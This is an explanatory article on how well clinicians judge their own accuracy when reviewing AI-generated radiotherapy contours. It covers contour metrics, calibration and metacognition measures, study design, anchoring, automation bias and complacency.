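# Overconfidence and calibration of clinicians reviewing AI-generated outputs

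## Auto-contours, clinical review and confidence

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming radiation at a tumour while keeping the dose to nearby healthy tissue low. Before treatment, someone has to outline on a scan the areas to treat and the areas to avoid. Clinicians used to draw these outlines, called contours, by hand, slice by slice. In many hospitals, software now draws them first, and a clinician reviews each auto-contour and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Similarly, in diagnosis, software flags a possible disease on a scan and a doctor decides whether to agree.

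Reviewing a contour feels easier than drawing one, but whether clinicians review contours as well as they think they do depends on what they are checking, what counts as an error, and what "confidence" means.

### From planning scan to dose plan

*Automated deep learning segmentation and planning for left-sided breast radiotherapy* (van Acht, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2026) studied the planning workflow at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven. A woman with early cancer in her left breast first has a CT scan in the position she will lie in for treatment. Software then outlines the whole left breast, which is the region to irradiate, along with her lungs, heart and right breast. Its developers trained it on scans that people had labelled, and it assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of the new scan to a structure or to none. Older "atlas" systems instead stretch the contours of earlier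 patients to fit the new patient.

Radiation oncologists, medical physicists and RTTs (radiation therapists, or therapeutic radiographers in Britain) then check the contours and edit them where they see a problem. The work passes between them, and each often waits for the person before. Who checks the contours varies between countries and departments. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024), the British professional body's advice to hospitals, it is usually the oncologist, but departments can delegate the task to a radiographer or a dosimetrist (a specialist in dose planning), and many already hand organ contours to trained planning staff. The person who approves a contour is responsible for its use.

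Once the team approves the contours, a second program proposes a dose plan. Staff adjust it if necessary, the oncologist and a physicist approve it, and the patient receives her treatment in 15 sessions. In a study by van Acht and colleagues, daily users of the system estimated that all this takes about 85 minutes of active work, with 37 working hours of waiting between steps.

The order of these steps matters because the planning software takes the approved contours as given. If the breast contour leaves out a strip of tissue, the plan isn't designed to cover that strip. The dose statistics can still look acceptable because the planner calculates them on the same faulty contour.

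A second person sometimes checks the contour. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiotherapy target volume definition and peer review, second edition* (2022) recommends that, before treatment starts, a colleague examine any contour that needed individual judgement. For routine contours that follow a protocol, such as whole-breast contours, a department may instead audit a sample afterwards, for example 10%. A physicist may also notice an odd contour while checking the plan. But for many patients, the first review is the only time anyone specifically checks the contour.

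### Errors in targets and errors in organs

Oncologists build a target volume in layers. The gross tumour volume (GTV) is the tumour they can see or feel. The clinical target volume (CTV) adds tissue likely to hold disease too small to see. The planning target volume (PTV) adds a safety margin for movement and imperfect positioning, which is 5 mm in Eindhoven. Some patients have no GTV, and for the woman above the CTV is the whole breast.

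Each layer is built from the one inside it, so an error in the GTV carries through to the others. If the GTV leaves out part of the tumour, the dose may miss that part, which lowers the chance of cure. A generous margin sometimes covers the missed part by chance, but daily imaging has allowed departments to shrink their margins, and the Royal College of Radiologists warns that clinicians can no longer rely on them to absorb contouring errors.

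Organs at risk are the healthy structures whose dose the planner must limit. If an organ's contour is too small, the planner does not protect the part outside it, and the patient may suffer unexpected side effects. If the contour is too large, the planner limits dose to tissue that needed no protection, and the tumour gets less dose where the organ sits against it.

Van Acht and colleagues made new treatment plans for 101 past patients with left-sided breast cancer and scored each plan on the contours clinicians had approved at the time. When the plans were based on completely unedited auto-contours, 23% of patients had a modelled probability of tumour control below 95%, and the average across all patients was 82%. When the plans used the corrected target but unedited organ contours, no patient fell below 95%. Modelled risks of heart disease and lung cancer changed by only about 0.1 percentage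 points. The researchers concluded that the organ edits had been clinically irrelevant in every case.

This result is striking, but it comes from one hospital, one treatment protocol and a mathematical model of outcomes. Errors in organ contours were also unlikely to do much harm in this setting. The typical average dose to the heart was about 1.1 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed dose) against a limit of 3 Gy, and none of the 101 patients had an organ contour that was plainly in the wrong place. Stereotactic radiotherapy, which delivers very high doses in a few sessions, leaves much less room for error, and a few millimetres on a small organ can change the plan. The harm depends on how close the error is to a place where the dose falls steeply.

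So far, software has mostly drawn organs, and targets that follow anatomical boundaries, such as the breast or prostate. The Royal College of Radiologists wrote in 2024 that commercial systems did not offer GTV contouring, but the United States already had an exception. AuntMinnie's *Vysioneer secures FDA clearance for brain tumor contouring software* (2021) reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared a product that outlines three types of brain tumour. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Varian's AI Contouring, which outlines brain metastases that a doctor has already diagnosed (FDA, 2026). Reviewers will increasingly be checking the contours where a miss does the most harm.

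### The Dice coefficient

Researchers usually score a contour by comparing it with a reference contour, which one expert or a group has drawn. The most common score is the Dice coefficient. Call the reference volume A and the volume under test B. Then

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the two volumes and |A∩B| is the size of their overlap. Two identical contours score 1, and two that do not touch score 0.

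Suppose a tumour measures 50 cm³, including a 2 cm³ extension on one side. The auto-contour is perfect except that it misses the extension. Its volume is 48 cm³, all of it inside the true tumour, so the score is 2 × 48 / (50 + 48) = 96/98, or 0.98. That is an excellent score, but if the extension is roughly round, the contour leaves a lump of tumour about 1.5 cm across outside the target.

A harmless contour can get the same score. If the 50 cm³ tumour were a sphere, shaving 2 cm³ evenly off its surface would move the contour inwards by about 0.3 mm, which no clinician would bother to correct. Dice measures how much volume is wrong, but not where. If the 2 cm³ lump were the patient's only tumour, missing it would score 0.

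A structure's size also distorts its Dice score. In the FDA's published summary of Varian's own tests, the software averaged 0.95 for the bowel bag, a large region that encloses the bowel, and 0.70 for the left lacrimal gland, a tiny structure near the eye. Yet the gland's contour was the closer fit, with an average distance of about 0.85 mm between the software's surface and the reference surface, compared with about 2.3 mm for the bowel bag.

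Clinical data from Eindhoven show the same weakness. Unedited contours of the planning target volume and of the heart both had a median Dice of 0.95 against the approved versions. Corrections to the target mattered for nearly a quarter of patients, at least in the model, while corrections to the heart mattered for none. There is no agreed Dice threshold above which a contour is safe, and it is hard to see how there could be one. A Dice of 0.95 for clinicians' edited contours therefore does not show that they caught the errors that mattered.

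### Experts disagree about the right answer

All of this assumes that the reference contour is correct, and often nobody can know whether it is. In *Interobserver Variation Within Planning Target Volume and Organs at Risk* (Baier, Koelbl and colleagues, 2026), ten senior radiation oncologists contoured the same patient with throat cancer, and their planning target volumes differed in size by a factor of nearly two.

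Clinicians disagree most where the edge is hardest to see. In *Interobserver variability in organ delineation on radiotherapy treatment planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, four physicians outlined tumours behind the nose, and the average Dice scores for the tumour were below 0.6. For large organs with clear boundaries, such as the brainstem and the jaw, the same physicians averaged above 0.8. Shared rules reduce the disagreement somewhat. *A GORTEC survey on low-risk CTV-P2 delineation in head and neck cancers* cites a comparison across 17 centres in which the median Dice between observers rose from 0.73 to 0.83 after they adopted an international consensus. However, agreement does not show that a contour is correct. The Royal College of Radiologists states that no test can prove a volume absolutely correct, and it warns that colleagues who all make the same mistake will approve each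 other's work.

Studies use different reference contours, so their scores are hard to compare. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited auto-contours. Some used a single expert's contour as the reference, one took a majority vote of three senior oncologists, several used an algorithm that estimates a consensus from everybody's outlines, and several had no reference at all. In at least two, the researchers built the reference for the edited contours from those same contours. If every editor overlooked the same software error, the error would become part of the reference. The Eindhoven study has a milder version of this problem, since its reference contours were ones that clinicians had approved after starting from the software's output.

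Some contours are clearly wrong, even though experts can disagree about others. Two good oncologists may place a fuzzy tumour edge 3 mm apart and both be reasonable, but no good oncologist would defend a contour that has missing slices or includes the windpipe in the oesophagus. Testing whether clinicians are overconfident requires establishing when they were wrong, which can be done much more firmly for these clear errors.

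### Trust, certainty and belief in one's own skill

Ask a clinician "how confident are you with auto-contouring?" and the answer could be about at least three different things.

A clinician's confidence could be about the software, as in "it draws hearts well". That is trust, and it can be compared with the software's error rate. Trust in a whole product is too coarse, because performance varies so much between structures. The Varian software averaged 0.95 for the bowel bag but scored 0.27 for the right coronary artery.

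A clinician's confidence could be about the case on the screen, as in "I am 90% sure that this heart contour is fine to approve". Over many cases, this kind of confidence can be checked against how often the clinician was right. Confidence could also be about the clinician's own ability, as in "I am good at spotting bad heart contours". Only measuring that clinician's performance can confirm this.

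Clinicians' trust in the software, confidence in their own reviewing and certainty about a particular contour can easily vary independently. A trainee may trust the software completely and doubt their own judgement. A consultant who has drawn contours by hand for twenty years may think the software mediocre but feel sure of catching its errors. Both might approve the same contour with the same certainty, for opposite reasons. A survey showing that staff trust their software is therefore weak evidence about whether they are overconfident as reviewers, and high trust is reasonable if the software performs well enough to justify it.

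Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose a clinician reviews 100 contours and is 90% sure of each decision. If 90 of the decisions are correct, the clinician is well calibrated. If only 75 are, the clinician is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Researchers have formal scores for the size of this mismatch. People are also called overconfident when they rate themselves as excellent reviewers but perform at an average level. Underconfidence is the opposite fault and mostly wastes time, as when a reviewer redraws contours that were already fine.

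However, good calibration does not guarantee good review. If 5 of every 100 auto-contours contain an error that would harm the patient, a clinician who approves all 100 with 95% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. But that clinician has caught none of the errors, so the review has not protected any patients.

A review protects the patient only if the clinician looks carefully enough to catch the errors. Confidence plausibly makes clinicians look less carefully, because one who already feels sure has little reason to scroll through the slices again, switch to another viewing plane or consult a colleague. This link is an assumption, and discipline could weaken it. The Royal College of Radiologists wants reviewers to check every structure on every slice in all three planes, and a clinician who did so would look equally carefully however sure they felt. But the same guidance describes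 the users of these systems as busy, and a busy reviewer probably stops looking once they feel sure. It therefore matters whether reviewers feel any less sure when a contour is wrong.

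## How to measure whether confidence matches skill at review

To find out whether a reviewer is overconfident, a researcher needs to know, for every contour in a test, whether the reviewer's decision was right and how sure the reviewer felt when making it. Psychologists developed most of the methods for comparing the two, using quizzes, memory tests and simple visual tasks. These methods work fairly well for contour review, but most become misleading when faulty contours are rare.

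### One reviewer and 100 contours

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 auto-contours. Twenty contain an important error and 80 are sound. The reviewer catches 12 of the errors and misses 8. Of the sound contours, the reviewer leaves 72 alone and needlessly edits 8. That makes 12 + 72 = 84 right decisions, or 84% accuracy. If the reviewer's confidence averaged 90%, then

gap = mean confidence − accuracy = 90% − 84% = 6 percentage points

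A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Six points sounds fairly harmless, but this reviewer missed 40% of the errors.

An average can also hide errors in confidence that cancel out. Someone who is 10 points too sure about half the contours and 10 points too doubtful about the rest has a gap of zero. A calibration curve avoids this problem by grouping decisions by stated confidence and plotting the share that were right in each group. Suppose our reviewer felt 95% sure of 80 decisions, of which 72 were right, and 70% sure of the other 20, of which 12 were right. The first group was 90% right and the second 60% right, so the reviewer was overconfident by 5 points in the first group and 10 in the second.

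Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a formula that turns the curve into a single number:

C = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here N is the number of decisions, Nⱼ is the number in group j, fⱼ is the confidence the reviewer stated for that group, and cⱼ is the share of the group that was right. For our reviewer, C = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.004, compared with 0 for perfect calibration.

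The Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts, skips the grouping:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − c)²

This time f is the confidence in a single decision, and c is 1 if that decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. Our reviewer scores 0.124, while someone who says "50%" for every decision always scores 0.25.

The Brier score mixes several things together. With a for overall accuracy, it splits into three parts:

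Brier score = a(1 − a) + C − R, where R = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (cⱼ − a)²

The first part depends only on accuracy. C is the calibration term from above. R, the resolution, is large when accuracy differs a lot between the confidence groups, so the person's doubts help predict whether they are right.

Fleming and Lau describe a quiz-taker who gets 60% of answers right, and who says "90% sure" after every right answer and "80% sure" after every wrong one. This person is far too confident but can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Their Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.262. Someone equally accurate who says "60% sure" every time, with no idea which answers are wrong, gets a better score of 0.24. A clinic would much rather have the first person checking contours, because a colleague could recheck everything marked 80%.

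### Telling right decisions from wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is what the first quiz-taker has and the second lacks. The usual measure is an area under a curve (AUC), which Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain as a probability. Pick one right decision and one wrong decision at random. The AUC is the chance that the person was surer of the right one, with ties counting half:

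AUC = P(surer when right) + ½ P(equally sure)

An AUC of 1 means confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it carries no information about which are right. Our reviewer was 95% sure of 72 of the 84 right decisions and 8 of the 16 wrong ones, and 70% sure of the rest. The chance of drawing a 95% from the right decisions and a 70% from the wrong ones is 72/84 × 8/16, or 0.43. Ties count as half, so the 0.5 chance of a tie adds 0.25, and the AUC is 0.68.

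Each confidence level serves as a cut-off, and the curve plots the share of right decisions that fall above it against the share of wrong decisions that do. Papers on diagnostic AI also report an AUC, but Li and Steyvers point out that it usually measures how well someone separates positive cases from negative ones. A radiologist could be very good at separating cancers from healthy scans and still be unable to tell which of their own calls were mistakes.

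Lowering every confidence rating by 20 points leaves the AUC unchanged, because only their order counts. Task difficulty does affect the AUC, however. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and found that the AUC rose strongly as tasks got easier. If checking a contour is easier than drawing one, clinicians will probably have a higher AUC when checking, even if they judge their own accuracy no better.

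Metacognitive efficiency is meant to correct for this. The researcher estimates how much a person's confidence reveals about their own errors, then divides that by how much information the person had for the task. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the information behind the decisions is missing from the confidence ratings. Rahnev found that the ratio removes most of the effect of difficulty, though it slightly overcorrects.

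But an AUC of 0.68 might still be useless for patient safety. Of our reviewer's 16 wrong decisions, 8 were missed errors and 8 were needless edits. Suppose the 8 wrong decisions the reviewer felt less sure about were all needless edits. Then the reviewer was 95% confident in every decision that missed an error, and a rule such as "ask a colleague whenever you feel doubtful" would have caught none of those errors.

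### When errors are rare

The size of the gap also depends on how many faulty contours happen to be in the test. Let p be the share of contours that are faulty. Our reviewer catches 60% of errors and leaves 90% of sound contours alone, so

expected accuracy = 0.6p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.3p

With mean confidence fixed at 90%, the gap is simply 0.3p. At 20 errors in 100 it is 6 points. At 5 errors in 100, expected accuracy rises to 88.5% and the gap falls to 1.5 points, although the reviewer still misses 40% of the errors. In a test where half the contours are faulty, the gap would be 15 points. Three researchers could test the same person and report anything from severe overconfidence to almost none. (This assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert when errors are rare, which may well be untrue.)

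At the low error rate, the clinician described earlier, who approves everything with 95% confidence, comes out ahead of the one who actually checks:

| 5 errors in 100 contours | Checks, always 90% sure | Approves everything, always 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60% | 0% |
| Expected accuracy | 88.5% | 95% |
| Gap | 1.5 points | 0 points |
| Brier score | 0.102 | 0.048 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
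| Gap on faulty contours | 30 points | 95 points |
| Gap on sound contours | 0 points | −5 points |

The useless reviewer scores better than the useful one on accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score. The AUC can't distinguish them because neither ever varies their confidence. Only the figures for faulty contours show which reviewer is useful. Any study of overconfidence in review should therefore report confidence and accuracy separately for faulty and sound outputs, along with how common the faulty ones were.

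The split figures also need careful interpretation, because reviewers don't know beforehand which contours are faulty. When errors are rare and hard to see, even a perfectly calibrated reviewer will look overconfident on the faulty contours. A 30-point gap there doesn't prove poor self-knowledge, but it does mean the reviewer's confidence gave little warning in the cases where the patient needed it.

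### Three meanings of overconfidence

All of the above concerns confidence in single decisions. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a reviewer believes they caught 16 of 20 errors but caught 12. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high among others. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate. For example, a reviewer might be 90% sure that the true tumour edge lies within 2 mm of the line on the screen, but such claims are right only half the time.

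The three don't reliably go together. On hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own score but wrongly believe that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without any appeal to vanity. After a test, people have only a rough impression of how they did, so a sensible guess falls between that impression and what they expected beforehand:

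estimate = α × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − α) × (impression afterwards)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Take a reviewer who expected to catch 16 of 20 errors, caught 12, and has an accurate but vague impression of having caught about 12. With α at 0.5, the estimate is 14, which is 2 too high. The reviewer knows even less about how colleagues did, so their guess for colleagues stays closer to 16. The reviewer overestimates their own score and still feels below average.

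Clinicians could therefore give modest answers when a survey asks whether they are better than average at checking contours, and still miss many errors. Confidence ratings for single contours are also limited because they can't separate overestimation from overprecision, since being too sure of one decision is both. Moore and Healy suggest also asking people about their performance over a whole set of items, and a question such as "how many of the errors do you think you caught?" would be very easy to add.

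### Five-point ratings, Dice scores and small tests

Many studies ask clinicians to rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and score their contours with the Dice coefficient. It is meaningless to convert a rating of 4 to 80%, compare it with a Dice of 0.75, and conclude that the clinician is overconfident by 5 points. A clinician who answers 4 isn't claiming to be right 80% of the time, and another might answer 3 with the same confidence. Dice measures overlap, not the probability of being right.

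Fleming and Lau point out that a confidence rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas a researcher can check a probability of 0.7 against what happened. If a clinician rates their confidence in every contour, a researcher can still calculate an AUC from the ratings, because AUC depends only on their order. A researcher who wants to use Dice could ask clinicians to predict their own Dice scores, then calculate the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

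A single rating for the whole task, such as "how good are you at checking contours, from 1 to 10?", is even less informative because it can't show why a clinician's rating is too high. The clinician may know which decisions were unreliable but dislike giving a low mark, or may not know which ones were unreliable.

Small tests also make these estimates imprecise. Our reviewer caught 12 of 20 errors, and the usual 95% range for the true detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. With 3 caught out of 5, it runs from 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be useful. The overall gap is uncertain too. On 100 contours, chance alone can move an accuracy of 84% by about 7 points either way, so even the 6-point gap in the first example might be luck. Estimating that accuracy to within 1.5 points would take roughly 2,300 contours.

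Measuring metacognitive sensitivity also takes many trials. Rahnev calculated each person's score twice, once from odd trials and once from even trials, and correlated the two. The correlation averaged 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100, so he recommends at least 100 trials per person in studies that compare individuals. Even then, scores from different days agreed poorly. For one common measure of metacognitive efficiency, the agreement was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400. Participants can complete hundreds of trials in a sitting on quick two-choice laboratory tasks like these, but a clinician checking head and neck scans slice by slice can't review that many cases. It would be unwise to label individual clinicians as having good or bad insight based on a dozen cases.

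### The Dunning–Kruger dispute

Kruger and Dunning reported in 1999 that the worst performers overrate themselves most, an idea that is now popular. In one of their tests of logical reasoning, people in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 68th. They argued that judging an answer takes the same skills as producing it, so unskilled people cannot see how badly they are doing. If this applies to radiotherapy, the reviewers who most need a second opinion would be the least likely to ask for one.

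However, luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose every reviewer in a department catches 60% of errors in the long run. Each takes a test with 10 faulty contours and estimates that they catch about 70%. By chance, about one in six will catch 4 or fewer, and about one in six will catch 8 or more. Those who caught 4 appear to overrate themselves by 30 points, and those who caught 8 appear to underrate themselves by 10. This looks like the Dunning–Kruger effect, even though all the reviewers are equally skilled and self-aware. On a second test, the unlucky reviewers would probably do better and the lucky ones worse, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

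The remedy is to rank people on one set of cases and measure their self-estimates on another. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) did this in *Skill and self-knowledge* with 151 students and graduates. Participants solved 48 visual puzzles to establish their skill, then solved 90 more and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each one. When asked at the end to estimate their overall score, less skilled people still overestimated themselves more.

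Their ratings on individual puzzles didn't fit the popular story, though. Poor performers were less good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but no worse than one would expect given how little they knew about the answers. They were also less confident than good performers. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that people are bad at guessing their overall score and tend to guess a similar, fairly optimistic figure, which is far too high for those who did badly and roughly right for those who did well. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the pattern without assuming that poor performers are especially unaware of their ability. They attribute it to the limits of the scale, because someone at the bottom can only overestimate their position.

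Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) disagree. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, they built a mathematical model of how people judge their own performance and concluded that low performers do respond less to evidence of how they are doing. The puzzle study does not rule this out. Its weakest participants were barely better than chance, yet their average confidence was about 2.3 out of 4, near the middle of the scale. McIntosh and colleagues argue that this is just how people use such scales. They may be right, but a confidence rating on this scale can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate.

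McIntosh and colleagues also allow an exception for someone who has learned the wrong rule, who will apply it with full confidence and get the wrong answer every time. This exception could matter a great deal for contouring. A clinician taught the wrong upper border for a structure would confidently approve bad contours and "correct" good ones.

AI assistance may change the pattern again. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on reasoning problems from a law school admission test. In the first, people using a chatbot scored about 3 points higher than a comparison group but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The usual slope, in which the weakest performers overrate themselves most, flattened or disappeared. That might be only because the chatbot evened out everyone's scores. The participants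 weren't clinicians reviewing contours, but a hospital shouldn't assume that only its weakest reviewers are overconfident.

### 126 scales in 132 papers

All of these measures depend on knowing which contours were faulty. Radiotherapy researchers have often asked clinicians to judge this, but their methods are inconsistent. Mackay, Little and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of the clinical assessment methods used to evaluate auto-contouring*, found 132 papers from January 2021 to June 2025 in which clinicians rated the quality of auto-contours. Those papers used 126 different scales, only three of which appeared word for word in more than one paper. The scales ranged from 2 to 100 points.

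In 100 of the papers, clinicians rated how much editing a contour needed. The papers often didn't define "major" and "minor" edits, or defined them in conflicting ways, so the same edit could count as minor in one study and major in another. This makes the results nearly impossible to combine across studies.

The raters are a problem too. In 29 papers a single clinician did all the rating, and another 9 didn't report the number of raters. Seventy-three papers didn't explicitly mention blinding, so the raters may have known whether they were judging software output or a colleague's work. A rater who distrusts software could easily give the same line a lower score if they knew software had written it. Of the 94 papers with several raters, only 28 showed individual scores. Mackay and colleagues found just 15 formal checks of consistency, such as kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

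Most of these studies were designed to test software rather than reviewers. But if one clinician's opinion decides that a contour is acceptable, the study can't show whether that clinician was overconfident in accepting it. Measured scores don't fully solve this. *A Review of the Metrics Used to Assess Auto-Contouring Systems in Radiotherapy* (Mackay, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review, covered 117 studies published in 2021. Of these, 113 used Dice, and 65 compared the software with a single manual contour. Only 31 compared the software's errors with the usual variation between or within observers, a comparison researchers need to tell a real error from an ordinary difference of opinion.

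### What an adequate study would need

An adequate study would first establish which contours are wrong. Several experts would outline each structure independently, without seeing the software's version. The researchers would count an auto-contour as faulty only if it fell clearly outside the range of the experts' outlines and the error changed the dose enough to matter. They would count it as sound only if it fell within that range, and would exclude doubtful cases from the main score. They would count an edit to a faulty contour as correct only if it fixed the error, since a reviewer can tidy one slice and miss the problem on another.

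The next difficulty is getting enough errors. Measuring one reviewer's detection rate to within 10 points takes roughly 90 faulty contours. At 5 errors per 100, that means 1,800 contours, too many for one clinician to review. Researchers could instead add more errors to the test and combine results from many reviewers. Thirty reviewers who each see 20 faulty contours make 600 decisions. The analysis would have to account for the reviewers seeing the same cases and sharing the same training, and the result would describe the group, not any one reviewer. The researchers should then recalculate the gap between confidence and skill for the error rate in a real clinic, and give some reviewers a long batch with few errors to see whether they still catch the same share.

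After reviewing each contour, and before any feedback, reviewers would state as a percentage how likely their decision was to be right. At the end, they would estimate how many errors they caught and how they rank among colleagues. Researchers who want to compare weak and strong reviewers would rank them on a separate set of cases. A second session on another day would show how stable the results are.

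The same clinicians should also contour comparable cases by hand and answer the same confidence question, with half of them starting on each task. Without that comparison, researchers who found clinicians overconfident when reviewing the software's contours could not tell whether reviewing contributed to it, because the clinicians might be just as overconfident about their own contours. The cases need to be about equally hard in both tasks, or the difference in difficulty would distort the AUC.

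The published results would give the share of errors caught and the share of sound contours needlessly edited, with the average confidence for each. They would include the calibration curve and the AUC, with margins of error, and report targets and organs separately. The researchers should also report how confident reviewers were in the faulty contours they approved, because those contours go on to treatment.

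## Why checking an output differs from doing the task unaided

A clinician drawing an oesophagus by hand has to look at the scan to know where the line goes, but can approve a contour drawn by software with a click, without looking at the scan. The Royal College of Radiologists calls reviewing and editing contours a separate skill from manual contouring and says it needs extra training. Both skills rest on the same knowledge of anatomy, so the difference must lie in how the reviewer uses it.

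### The steps of a review

When software has outlined the oesophagus on a scan of a patient with a tumour close to it in the middle of the chest, the reviewer has to work out where the outline should run, search for places where it departs from that, judge whether each departure matters for the radiation dose, correct those that do, and decide when to stop.

A clinician's expectation of where a contour should go comes from the scan, anatomy and the department's protocol. Protocols can define the same structure differently for different treatments. In the College's examples, "heart" means the heart alone when treating lymphoma, but the heart and the pulmonary artery in stereotactic treatment of the lung. A reviewer with the wrong protocol in mind will approve a wrong contour, and someone drawing by hand could make the same mistake. But the person drawing has to form some expectation before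 they start, while the reviewer can adopt the software's contour as their own expectation. Asking whether a contour looks like an oesophagus is a weak test, because the software was trained to produce shapes that look like one.

A reviewer has to search for an error that may not exist and could be anywhere, a task with no real counterpart in drawing. The College lists common software errors: including part of the windpipe in the oesophagus because both can contain air, stopping a structure short, missing an organ where a tumour has pushed it aside, and skipping slices. People rarely make some of these errors, so years of checking colleagues' work only partly prepare a reviewer to catch them. From the usual angle, an outline that ends 3 cm too early can look perfect on every slice it covers, so the reviewer has to notice that it is missing from the others or view the scan from the side.

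Someone drawing by hand just tries to put the line in the right place, while a reviewer starts with a line in roughly the right place and also has to judge whether the difference would affect the dose enough to be worth fixing. The College advises editing only when the edit would affect the treatment plan, and it worries about clinicians who retouch contours to make them look more human. That advice is sensible, given that organ edits in Eindhoven made no clinical difference. However, the reviewer usually decides before anyone has calculated the plan, and so has to predict where the dose will fall steeply. A wrong prediction could mean ignoring a 3 mm error right beside the target, or spending ten minutes on one that the beam never comes near.

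Correcting a contour is the step most like drawing one from scratch. It goes wrong when the reviewer fixes one slice and forgets the adjacent slices, or keeps adjusting a bad contour that would be quicker to delete and redraw.

Then the reviewer has to decide when to stop checking. A clinician drawing a contour by hand can see how much is left to draw, but an auto-contour looks finished from the start, however little of it anyone has checked. Overconfidence could therefore do the most damage at this step.

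Confidence might not always shorten a review, though. Koch describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, but those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating its output more actively. These were self-reports about office work, so they are weak evidence about oncologists. Still, confidence in the software could make a clinician's review less thorough, while confidence in their own judgment could make it more thorough.

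### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Suppose the edge of a tumour is blurred over 6 mm, and a clinician working alone would draw the line near the outside of the blur. The auto-contour runs along the inside, which is also defensible, so the clinician leaves it or moves it out by 2 mm. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the target is smaller than the one the clinician would have drawn alone.

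Auto-contours should influence reviewers most where the scan leaves the most room for opinion, so more at tumour edges than around large, clear organs. The College adds that auto-contours tend to have smooth edges and plausible shapes, which makes some of their errors harder to spot.

Anchoring can also help, because moving towards the software's line improves the contour if that line is better than the clinician's own. Anchoring should also make a department's contours more consistent, though that would happen even if everybody were moving towards a bad line.

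In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied bladder cancer treatment in which the team adapts the plan to the patient's anatomy at the treatment session. They found that the accuracy of physician-supervised contours depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's initial contours, and they attributed this to bias. They may well be right, but some scans are hard, and software and doctors would both do badly on those even if the software had no influence on the doctors. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment in which clinicians receive different draft contours for the same scan.

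*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT* provides some contrary evidence. It compared contours drawn from scratch with edited auto-contours and found no significant difference in how often oncologists judged them acceptable. The comparison covered only 96 structures, and a bias could have gone undetected in a sample that small, according to the paper. Acceptability is also an imprecise measure, since the tumour contour in the example above would probably have been judged acceptable.

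### Automation bias

Automation bias means favouring a machine's output despite evidence or knowledge that it is wrong. It overlaps with anchoring but has a different cause, because it depends on the reviewer knowing, or believing, that the answer came from a machine. A line drawn by a student could anchor a consultant just as well as one drawn by software.

Suppose the reviewer notices that the oesophagus contour bulges towards the windpipe. The reviewer would fix this without hesitation if a trainee had drawn the contour, but if it came from software that has been right for months, the reviewer may decide that the software has detected something subtle and leave the bulge. Looking harder would not have prevented this error, because the reviewer saw the bulge but misjudged it.

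According to the College's definition, reviewers "eventually" come to favour the software, which implies that the bias grows with use. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says the bias is worse under time pressure and heavy workloads. Yet hospitals often buy these tools to relieve those pressures.

*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. This is fairly direct evidence that the bias exists among clinicians, but the 6% figure can't be carried over to contouring. In diagnosis, the advice is a named disease that a doctor can accept or reject. A contour is hundreds of small placements, and a clinician might overrule the software on some and defer to it on others.

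### Falling vigilance when errors are rare

AHRQ also describes automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. When errors are rare, people gradually become less watchful and miss the few that occur. The agency bases this on research into how people work with automation generally and gives no figures for contour review.

This could happen without anyone being lazy. After 200 sound heart contours, a reviewer has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and other patients are waiting. Reviewers also overestimate the software's reliability because they don't see the errors they miss. Someone who misses half the errors will think the software fails half as often as it does, and so feel justified in checking even more quickly.

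Testing the software before introducing it doesn't solve this. The College recommends that departments ideally try it on at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol. If a serious failure occurs in 1 patient in 100, there is an 82% chance that none of those 20 cases will contain it. The College therefore says that clinician review is the only method that can catch one-off failures. So the errors that reach the daily reviewer are the rare ones, which people are worst at watching for.

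A related problem is what the College calls review fatigue. Clinicians can get used to a systematic error that slowly becomes more common, for example after a change in the scanner's software, and never report it. To catch such errors, the College recommends rerunning the auto-contouring system at least once a year on a stored set of test scans.

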